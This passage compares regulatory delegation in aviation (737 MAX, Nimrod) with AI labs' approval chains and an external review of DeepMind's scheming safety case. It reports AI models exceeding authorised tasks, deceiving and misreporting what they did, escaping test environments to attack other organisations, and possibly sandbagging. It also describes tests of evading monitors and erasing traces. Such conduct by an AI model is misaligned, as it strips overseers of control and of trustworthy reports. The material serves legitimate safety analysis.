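The most obvious objection is that designees work for the company whose product they assess. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his co-author Wesley Smith complained that the FAA relied on an "honor system". Others have described the agency as a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to dominate its regulator. Several official reviews largely dismissed the concern on the grounds that crashes cost manufacturers dearly. For example, after a series of DC-10 accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines around the world cancelled options to buy the plane, and few bought its successor. Its maker, McDonnell Douglas, eventually merged with Boeing.

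Downer finds this reply credible but incomplete. Manufacturers risk their future on new designs in a very competitive market, and an engineer who helped build a system is unlikely to be its most impartial judge. If a manufacturer's interests always matched the public's, certification would be largely unnecessary. A company can want to avoid a crash and still underestimate the risk of one, especially when a delay would certainly cost it money and the crash may never happen.

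Another objection is that deciding who counts as an expert can exclude important knowledge, as the sociologist Sheila Jasanoff warns. In aviation, insiders tend to define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash. Campaigners for smoke hoods and rear-facing seats have therefore struggled to be heard, although the force of the impact is survivable in about 80 per cent of US airline accidents. A regulator that defers to the industry's engineers on technical questions may also adopt their view of which questions matter.

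The FAA's lack of knowledge is also probably less inevitable than Downer suggests. A regulator can hire people who have designed aircraft, and an "intelligent customer" in the nuclear industry can challenge work that it could not do itself. The FAA could probably never match a manufacturer's knowledge of a whole aircraft, as Downer argues, but it might need to do so only for the few features most likely to cause a disaster.

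### How MCAS changed during development

The Boeing 737 MAX should have suited delegated approval, since it was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved design must assess the parts it changes and anything they affect, but not the rest. Some parts of the MAX had to meet current rules, while others only had to meet rules from as far back as 1967. The FAA also let Boeing omit a modern crew-alerting system, common in new designs since 1982, after Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive.

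The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which affected how it handled in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. That version acted only after receiving signals from two kinds of sensor, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees.

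During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to deal with this. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed one of the two conditions. A single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air, could now trigger MCAS repeatedly.

Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation of MCAS within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would by then have moved the stabiliser just over one degree, which Boeing thought pilots could easily overcome. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result catastrophic. The final version of MCAS could complete a full movement in less time than that, just over nine seconds.

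Boeing classed a false activation of the system as hazardous, so its probability had to be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-1,000 probability that the aircraft would be flying in certain conditions at the time, so a failure probability of one in 10,000 was low enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this approach was not standard and that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests. Whether the system met the limit therefore depended on a judgement about which probabilities to multiply.

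On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of fault brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157. MCAS did what its requirements specified, so stricter adherence to DO-178C alone would probably not have prevented either crash.

### What the FAA delegated and what its specialists knew

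The FAA initially let Boeing's unit accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans, and it delegated more as work progressed. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too. The international team concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The team did not blame the amount of delegation in itself.

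The inspector general's office at the US Department of Transportation compiled a timeline of the certification (DOT OIG, 2020). Courthouse News reports that, according to the timeline, FAA staff involved in flight tests knew of the change to MCAS, but certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training said they did not. AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reports that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power to lower the nose.

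The information that reached the FAA was fragmented. The MAX was a modified design, so many of its certification documents were revisions of older ones, and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis too late to influence the design, and the summary omitted the analysis's assumptions. Mention of MCAS also disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that evaluated training was not fully aware of the system.

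The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that if FAA specialists had known the details of MCAS, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because the system used the stabiliser in a new way. The paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots use to raise or lower the nose. The reviewers had hindsight, but nine foreign aviation authorities contributed to the review, and its view is good evidence that a better-informed regulator could have found the problem.

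The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which Democratic staff published in September 2020, was more critical of delegation. It describes four occasions when Boeing employees with FAA authority did not represent the agency's interests, though not all of this conduct broke FAA rules. In 2013 one agreed to a plan not to emphasise that MCAS was new, because Boeing feared extra costs and more demanding certification and training. In 2016 another questioned whether pilots could cope with repeated activations and what a faulty sensor would do. Boeing did not properly address these concerns, and the employee did not pass them on to the FAA. Four employees knew about the ten-second response in the simulator, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

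In a 2016 Boeing survey that a whistleblower gave the committee, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing's procedures also discouraged them from going to the FAA. They had to try to settle a problem inside the unit first, and they had to give the unit a summary of any technical discussion with an FAA engineer. Downer's second-order regulator depends on hearing which projects worry engineers, and these procedures made that harder.

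The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts, including in a dispute over lightning protection on the 787. More specialists would not have helped in such cases, because managers had overruled specialists who had already found a problem.

The committee called this regulatory capture. Its senior Republicans said in a statement that AJOT published that summer that the FAA had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that needed re-evaluating. DOT OIG also concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. An aircraft with a fatal flaw could therefore be approved even when the process was followed correctly. DOT OIG added that Boeing's unit was not adequately independent, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

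The MAX also shows a limit of service experience as evidence. Decades of flying had shown that earlier 737s were safe, but provided no evidence about a function those aircraft did not have. The Changed Product Rule lets regulators give credit for an old design, and the international team found that the rule handled separate changes well but their combined effects poorly.

### The 2020 reform law and Boeing's authority since

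Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they showed a high angle of attack. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the agency appointed a board of independent experts to evaluate the redesign. The MAX returned to service in November 2020.

The next month, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and about how that system might fail. Unless the task is routine, the FAA may not delegate findings on features whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. The FAA must approve each new member of a design company's unit, and the law prohibits managers from interfering with the unit's work.

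These provisions closely match what went wrong with MCAS. The requirement to disclose such systems is probably the most useful, because it does not depend on an FAA engineer asking the right question. The ban on interference is harder to enforce. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay decisions. According to DOT OIG, its recommendation that the FAA update the Changed Product Rule is still open.

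The FAA never withdrew all of Boeing's delegated authority. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. FAA officials tried to restore Boeing's power to issue certificates in 2023, but the inspector general found that they had used no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787 decision, according to View from the Wing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which stopped the effort.

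In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years. From that September, Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) announced in July that, over eight months, findings about production quality were comparable whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026 and said it would continue its own inspections and audits.

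This was a better test of delegation than most, because the FAA could compare Boeing's findings with its own on similar aircraft from the same factories. But both sets of inspectors know how to check whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that Boeing's engineers would recognise a dangerous assumption in a new design and tell the FAA about it. The July decision did not let Boeing approve the designs of two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

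## Layered sign-off and what each signature adds

Organisations seldom let one person approve a dangerous project. Many Boeing engineers and FAA staff sign findings about parts of an airliner before the agency approves it, and a British reactor's safety case goes to internal reviewers, a safety committee and the regulator. Several signatures will probably reassure a board more than one would, but whether that extra confidence is justified depends on what each person meant by signing.

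Suppose four people have signed under the word "Approved" on the report about the AI model that supposedly cannot break into well-protected systems, but for different reasons. A security engineer signed after checking the claim by rerunning some of the attacks and reading the logs. A quality manager signed after checking only that the testers had followed the company's procedure. The head of the product signed to accept the risk and take responsibility for going ahead despite the doubts in the report. A company lawyer signed to show that he had received a copy.

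The board could easily conclude that four people think the model is safe, when only the engineer examined that question. Acceptance of risk is particularly easy to misread. The person who decides whether the remaining risk is worth taking has authority over the project but may know little about computer security. She can only accept the risks she knows about, so if the report omits a type of attack that the testers never tried, her signature does not meaningfully cover it.

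### When another signature adds assurance

An extra reviewer adds most when she looks at something the others have not. If three people read the same summary of the tests, a mistake in the summary will mislead all of them, which is the problem of correlated doubt again. A fourth reviewer who opens the test logs or interviews the testers may find the mistake.

A signer must also be able to refuse, or to get her objection to someone who can. A British nuclear safety committee cannot refuse, but its important objections reach a regulator that can. An engineer has no comparable power if her manager can ask a colleague to sign instead. A formal right to refuse doesn't help her much either if using it would end her career.

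It is harder to tell whether reviewers are relying on one another. In an invented example, a reviewer who knows that nobody else will read a report finds 80 per cent of its serious errors. The company adds two reviewers, and all three read less carefully because they expect the others to catch what they miss. If each now finds 40 per cent of the errors, independently of the others, all three miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. Together they find 78 per cent, slightly less than the first reviewer found alone.

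The board member has to trust the security engineer about the attacks, as Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert. This reliance becomes harmful when each thinks the other has done the checking, or when somebody later counts the board member's signature as a second check of the tests.

### The Nimrod safety case

Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the 2006 fire that killed 14 people on the RAF Nimrod XV230 describes a chain of signatures that added almost nothing. No single incident since the Falklands War had killed more British service personnel (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*).

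RAF Nimrod XV230 was lost probably because fuel overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and reached a hot duct. Designers had created this danger in three stages, in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so it had existed for years before anyone wrote a safety case for the aircraft. Three organisations worked on that safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave, in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

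BAE Systems, the defence manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. These groups overlapped, and the fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified.

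The customer, the Nimrod Integrated Project Team at the Ministry of Defence, carried out the third phase. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the safety case without adequate supervision. The team signed off BAE's work without reading the reports carefully or otherwise checking it. It then had to judge the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated the duct fire "Tolerable", accepting a risk that nobody had properly assessed.

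QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. It never clarified what this role involved, and the person it sent to the critical handover meeting was inadequately briefed. It later signed off BAE's work without having read any of the reports. Anyone who saw that signature would have assumed that an outside expert had examined the safety case.

Each organisation left the difficult work to another. BAE passed on unfinished analysis with recommendations for others to follow up. The project team, in Haddon-Cave's words, "outsourced its thinking", and the adviser approved what the other two had apparently settled. All three also believed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. The duct of another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

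Both the project team and QinetiQ could have withheld their signatures, so lack of power does not explain the failure. Lack of expertise explains only part of it. Judging whether a hot duct could ignite fuel takes an engineer, but anyone who opened the reports and counted the open hazards could have seen that the work was incomplete. A lay director who spent an hour counting them could probably have done more good than QinetiQ did by signing as independent adviser.

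Haddon-Cave also blamed years of reorganisation and cuts at the ministry, whose logistics organisation had a target of reducing costs by 20 per cent in five years. He rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety" and attributed the problems to structure, culture and procedure. Signatures can therefore be worthless even in an organisation that cares about safety.

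Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry bring safety cases in-house, make them more focused and proportionate, and rename them "Risk Cases". The new name addresses a complaint close to Leveson's. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists, among Haddon-Cave's criticisms, safety cases that confirm an aircraft is safe instead of uncovering its risks. He proposed an independent authority to control military airworthiness, based on four principles: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He also asked for changes in the relationships between the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ, and for a culture in which people report problems and question one another's work.

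Under the proposal to write safety cases in-house, the people who fly and maintain an aircraft will understand its case better, but they may also share the case's assumptions. The independent authority is meant to correct for this, though it can do so only if its staff read the reports.

### OpenAI's chain of approval

Large AI companies have also set up chains of approval. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes how Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, and how Google DeepMind uses several internal councils. At OpenAI, the chain runs from the Safety Advisory Group, through company leadership, to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

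The standard these bodies apply has changed quickly. In May 2026 OpenAI described its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. That summer, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI considered the original version, largely written in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. Sign-off that a model meets a framework gives less assurance if the company no longer trusts the framework.

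On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for further layers that apply during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. This proposal is weaker than requiring a safety case for every run. OpenAI wrote that the documentation would "ideally" amount to a safety case, called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

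*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, describes the proposed steps in detail. Once the safety case is complete, another team member writes a critical report that identifies possible flaws and separately assesses the risk. The training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The board committee and other internal oversight bodies can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security vulnerability, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

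The critical report resembles the countercase in Assurance 2.0 and is the step most likely to produce new information. The critic asks how the safety case could be wrong and leaves a written objection. But a critic who shares a manager with the safety case's writers will have less freedom to object than an outsider.

The three vetoes may provide fewer than three independent checks. ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese report, explains that the senior managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. These managers include the head and vice-president of research, and one of them also has a veto. By signing, that person would mostly be accepting responsibility for a project they already run.

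The head of safety may not be fully separate either. aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* reports that, after a reorganisation in 2026, OpenAI's safety teams answer to a vice-president of research and safety, who answers to the chief research officer. Reporting lines change often, and a head of safety can still veto a superior's project, though that would take more courage than vetoing a project in another department.

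Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would also give vetoes to the board and to members of the technical staff, so that the power isn't confined to one level of management. More vetoes would make it more likely that somebody stops a dangerous run, but also that somebody stops a safe one. They would help most if the added people saw different evidence, as an engineer who works on a run every day does. A fourth executive who reads the same file as the other three probably wouldn't.

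The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. The reviews OpenAI described in November, before internal use and before public release, cover those later stages. The role of more senior reviewers is less definite. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee, but OpenAI does not promise that either body will examine each one.

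These reviews can add something because the evidence changes between stages. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used for long tasks, where it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access. Rereading the original test results would not have revealed those failures. But the company discovered them only after its staff had started using the model, so a review based on experience at one stage does not protect against harm during that stage.

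Some of these layers were in force by the end of November 2026, while others were still only recommendations that OpenAI was starting to adopt.

| Layer | What it can stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documentation, ideally a safety case | A training run | Recommended in September; in November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases |
| Critical report and the training team's reply | Nothing directly | Recommended in September, with adoption under way |
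| Separate vetoes for senior leaders | A training run | Recommended in September, with adoption under way |
| Access for the board committee and auditors | Nothing directly | Recommended in September, with adoption under way |
| Safety review between stages | Internal use or public release | In force |
| Board committee's power over releases | Public release | In force |

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people intend. OpenAI had therefore already made one test a condition of internal use before it published the September guidelines.

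### Evidence that the layers can stop a model

A layer that never stops anything may be useless, or the projects it reviews may all be good. OpenAI's layers have stopped or delayed several projects. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had often asked for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, quotes the testimony. This shows that the committee does more than receive documents, though requesting a delay tests its power less than a permanent refusal would.

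In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because, it told Axios, it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company expanded testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI thus put the burden of proof on the claim that the model was safe. The imaginary board member could apply the same rule by refusing a release until the testers can rule out the dangerous ability.

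The clearest case of refused sign-off is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model exceeded its authorised tasks, was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its authority.

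The model OpenAI refused to release was better in some respects, and Mowshowitz thought the decision left its rival Anthropic in a strong position. But OpenAI had released the previous version less than a month before, and it hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman, the chief executive, treated the decision as normal business because the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons not to release it. The case is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a release, but weaker evidence that a safety officer could stop a model that customers badly wanted.

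The release decision also reveals little about the vetoes in the September guidelines. OpenAI announced the decision on the day it published the guidelines, and the vetoes concern training runs rather than releases.

### Warnings that did not stop the work

Earlier in 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring new models during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say the company added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI models escaped from their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations.

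OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He also said it had continued to improve its security but recognised "a need to move faster".

The new guidelines would have changed some of this. The two employees' emails contained roughly what a critical report should. The executives replied that they had a release date, so a duty to reply would have made little difference. A veto would have helped only if its holder had agreed with the employees. The board committee's right to see the safety case may matter more, because a written objection could then reach people who do not manage the release schedule.

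Staff also have to be willing to write such objections. Around the time the guidelines appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information.

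OpenAI did not publish the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Even if the company's account is accurate, an employee who does not know what the limits are may soften a critical report, and the signatures above hers would look the same either way.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned that autumn. In an Atlantic essay excerpted in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he wrote that his colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" to keep ordinary human error from leading to disaster. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he also argued that rules alone would not be enough and that the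 culture had to change. The Nimrod case supports this argument, since the Ministry of Defence had such layers but the people in them assumed that the aircraft was safe.

California made a similar complaint when it sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleged the company's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. These are allegations, and most of the incidents criticized happened before OpenAI adopted its new layers. The record therefore shows that serious warnings went unheeded under the older arrangements, but it is too short to show whether the same would happen under the new ones.

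In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects approval by safety case to fail under pressure, even with outside auditors. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a highly capable model is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies press them to continue. He fears that the companies will then carry on dangerously with "a stamp of approval". The GPT-6.1 decision partly answers this concern because OpenAI did hold a model back, but that model had become measurably worse than its predecessor, which gave the company a definite reason to refuse. A reviewer with a mixed result from a test that nobody fully trusts will find it much harder to justify a veto to colleagues who want to proceed.

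## AI safety cases built on evaluations, and what outside reviewers found

In May 2025 Google DeepMind published an attempt at the kind of safety case that Westover thinks nobody can yet make. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their review illustrates what outsiders can learn from such a document and how long it takes them.

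The idea of writing safety cases for advanced AI dates mainly from 2024, when Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed it, noting that six British industries already used safety cases. They focused on decisions to release a model and on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) then proposed that each case should state its arguments, its evidence, objectives that define "safe enough", and a scope, meaning the conditions under which the case holds.

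In Buhl and colleagues' worked example, the objective is to keep the chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million per year. The evidence consists of tests, expert opinions and forecasts, none of which could measure so small a risk. They offer the example only to show the format and do not claim that such a case would be sound. They also point out that a company making a safety case must not only show that its model stays below the danger thresholds in its own safety framework but also explain why a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

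Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks.

### From a threat to a test result

Most early AI safety cases rely on an inability argument, as the imaginary board member's report does. Her company's staff would have built theirs in five steps:

1. They describe a threat, such as a criminal using the model to break into a bank.
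2. They identify an ability the model would need, such as finding an unknown security flaw and exploiting it without human guidance.
3. They cannot let the model attack a real bank, so they build practice networks. These are proxy tasks, which stand in for the activity that worries them.
4. They run the tests, and the model fails.
5. They infer that the model lacks the ability in general, and so could not carry out the threat once customers have it.

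An inability argument has to hold even if the model is trying to cause harm and nothing restrains it. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) distinguishes direct from indirect inability arguments. To show directly that a model cannot manipulate people, testers would have it try to manipulate volunteers. They could also argue indirectly, by showing that it lacks a skill that manipulation requires, such as working out what another person believes. Indirect tests are often easier to run, but they add the assumption that the skill is necessary.

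*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups arguments that a model lacks an ability with arguments that it refuses to help, calling both "intrinsic." This could mislead an approver, because somebody may find a way to make a model comply if it has been trained to refuse, but not if it truly lacks the ability.

The last step, from the tests to real use, is the hardest to justify. Failure on a test of a dangerous ability is reassuring, but a model can fail a proxy task and still be unsafe in use. The practice networks may be harder to break into than a real bank's. A customer may give the model better tools than the testers did, along with a memory of earlier attempts. The model may have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. It may also be able to cause the harm without the tested ability.

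Researchers could measure part of this gap. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes scoring how similar tasks are, then checking that results on a proxy task predict results on similar tasks before anyone applies them to less similar ones. Its example of a strong enough prediction is an R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in the other results. That may be reasonable for research, but leaving up to three-quarters of the variation unexplained is a lot for someone approving a dangerous release. If the real activity is an attack on a bank, researchers also cannot make the final comparison between it and the proxy.

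### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

DeepMind's safety case, by Mary Phuong and colleagues, concerns misalignment, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend. Researchers call it scheming when a model pursues such goals secretly. The team wanted to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a new model, could not cause severe harm by scheming inside the company. They considered three threats: sabotaging code, sabotaging research, and misleading people who make important decisions.

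Their top claim is that the model could not cause severe harm in a given setting even if it were misaligned. The argument for this claim has two branches.

In the first branch, they argue that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. One is stealth, meaning it could avoid its overseers' notice as well as the most skilled humans could. They reason that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. The other is basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about AI models and how companies use them, applying those facts to its own situation, and looking for more information about it.

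In the second branch, they argue from tests that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities, stealth and situational awareness. Five tests concern stealth. In one, the model must do something it should not and then remove the traces, and in another it must word forbidden content so that an automated monitor misses it. Eleven tests concern situational awareness. In most of these, the model can complete its task only by noticing a restriction in its settings and changing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably pass the awareness tests, and it did poorly on the stealth tests that most directly involve concealment.

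Phuong and colleagues listed many doubts about their own case. A model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code too complex for people to check. It might act faster than people can respond, or have more opportunities to cause harm than an employee. A company might oversee AI models less closely than it oversees staff, because there is too much output to read or oversight costs money. The tests might be too specific to reveal much about other kinds of sabotage. The model might have underperformed on them, and the few human results used for comparison varied widely. Phuong and colleagues still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors over the next four months.

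### How the outsiders worked

Six people reviewed the case, each for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four months of one person's full-time work. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft of their paper near the end.

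The review used Assurance 2.0, the method that treats recorded doubts as part of the case. Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the method, co-wrote the paper, so the review is a weak test of whether Assurance 2.0 works better than other methods. It is a better test of DeepMind's argument, because other people can check most of the objections against the published document.

Each reviewer first read DeepMind's safety case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle too early on one view. They then examined the case's scope, drew up their own model of the system, and worked out several ways an AI model inside Google could cause severe harm. Two reviewers checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. Others looked up the cited sources and weighed the test results. Finally, the team wrote counter-cases arguing that DeepMind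 had not justified its conclusion.

The reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters for the argument, half of which DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind's own list of doubts was therefore a useful start but a poor guide to the total number, even though the reviewers praised the document as unusually open about its weaknesses.

### An unclear claim and a missing system

The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming. The top claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, while most of the text concerns only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not say how much harm counts as severe, so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might mean use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people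 use.

DeepMind also did not describe the system in which the model would work. The reviewers' own description lists eleven components, including the software that gives the model tasks, its memory, its tools, the monitors, and the people who approve its work. DeepMind mainly tested one of these, the model itself. If the other components give the model information about its surroundings, or let it combine many harmless-looking steps, the model may need less awareness and stealth of its own.

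If a model needs both stealth and awareness to cause severe harm, DeepMind only has to show that it lacks one of them. The reviewers replied that either might be enough. A model with stealth but little awareness could cause harm if somebody gave it the information it lacked, and one that was aware but not very stealthy might persuade staff to relax their oversight.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has each ability. If the doubts are independent, the chance that the model has what it needs to cause harm is 1 per cent if harm requires both abilities, and 19 per cent if either is enough. But the doubts are probably not independent, since both groups of results come from similar kinds of test. If a single flaw, such as deliberate underperformance, explained all the doubt about both abilities, the chance would be 10 per cent in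 either case.

### The CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples

DeepMind's argument about stealth rests on the assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for this, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning by analogy. They offered two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

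In both events, one bad change passed through ordinary controls into a system that could do a lot of damage, and it didn't need great stealth to get through. A misaligned model that writes code might cause similar harm with a single change that its reviewers accept.

Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, so DeepMind could reply that they are irrelevant to deliberate sabotage. That reply would defend the narrower claim about scheming, but the top claim covers any severe harm by a misaligned model, and the reviewers understood that DeepMind had worded it broadly on purpose. They also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 through a trader's hidden bets. This may be the best of the three examples, because the trader deliberately deceived his employer and was probably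 not one of the world's most skilled saboteurs.

### What the test results support

The reviewers weighed each result by asking whether it was more likely if a claim was true than if it was false, the same comparison that Goldman and Assurance 2.0 use. They answered in words because any numbers would have been highly subjective.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
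| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth in use | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tests | Moderate |
| Failing those tests shows a lack of basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks basic situational awareness in use | Weak |

The same test result can support one claim much better than another. In an invented example, a model that lacks stealth fails a test 95 per cent of the time, a model that can be stealthy on exactly this kind of task fails 20 per cent of the time, and a model that can be stealthy only with the tools and memory it has in real use fails 70 per cent of the time. If a reviewer starts from even odds between the first and second kinds, a failure should make them about 83 per cent confident that the model is not the second. If they start from even odds between the first and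 third, it should make them only about 58 per cent confident that the model is not the third.

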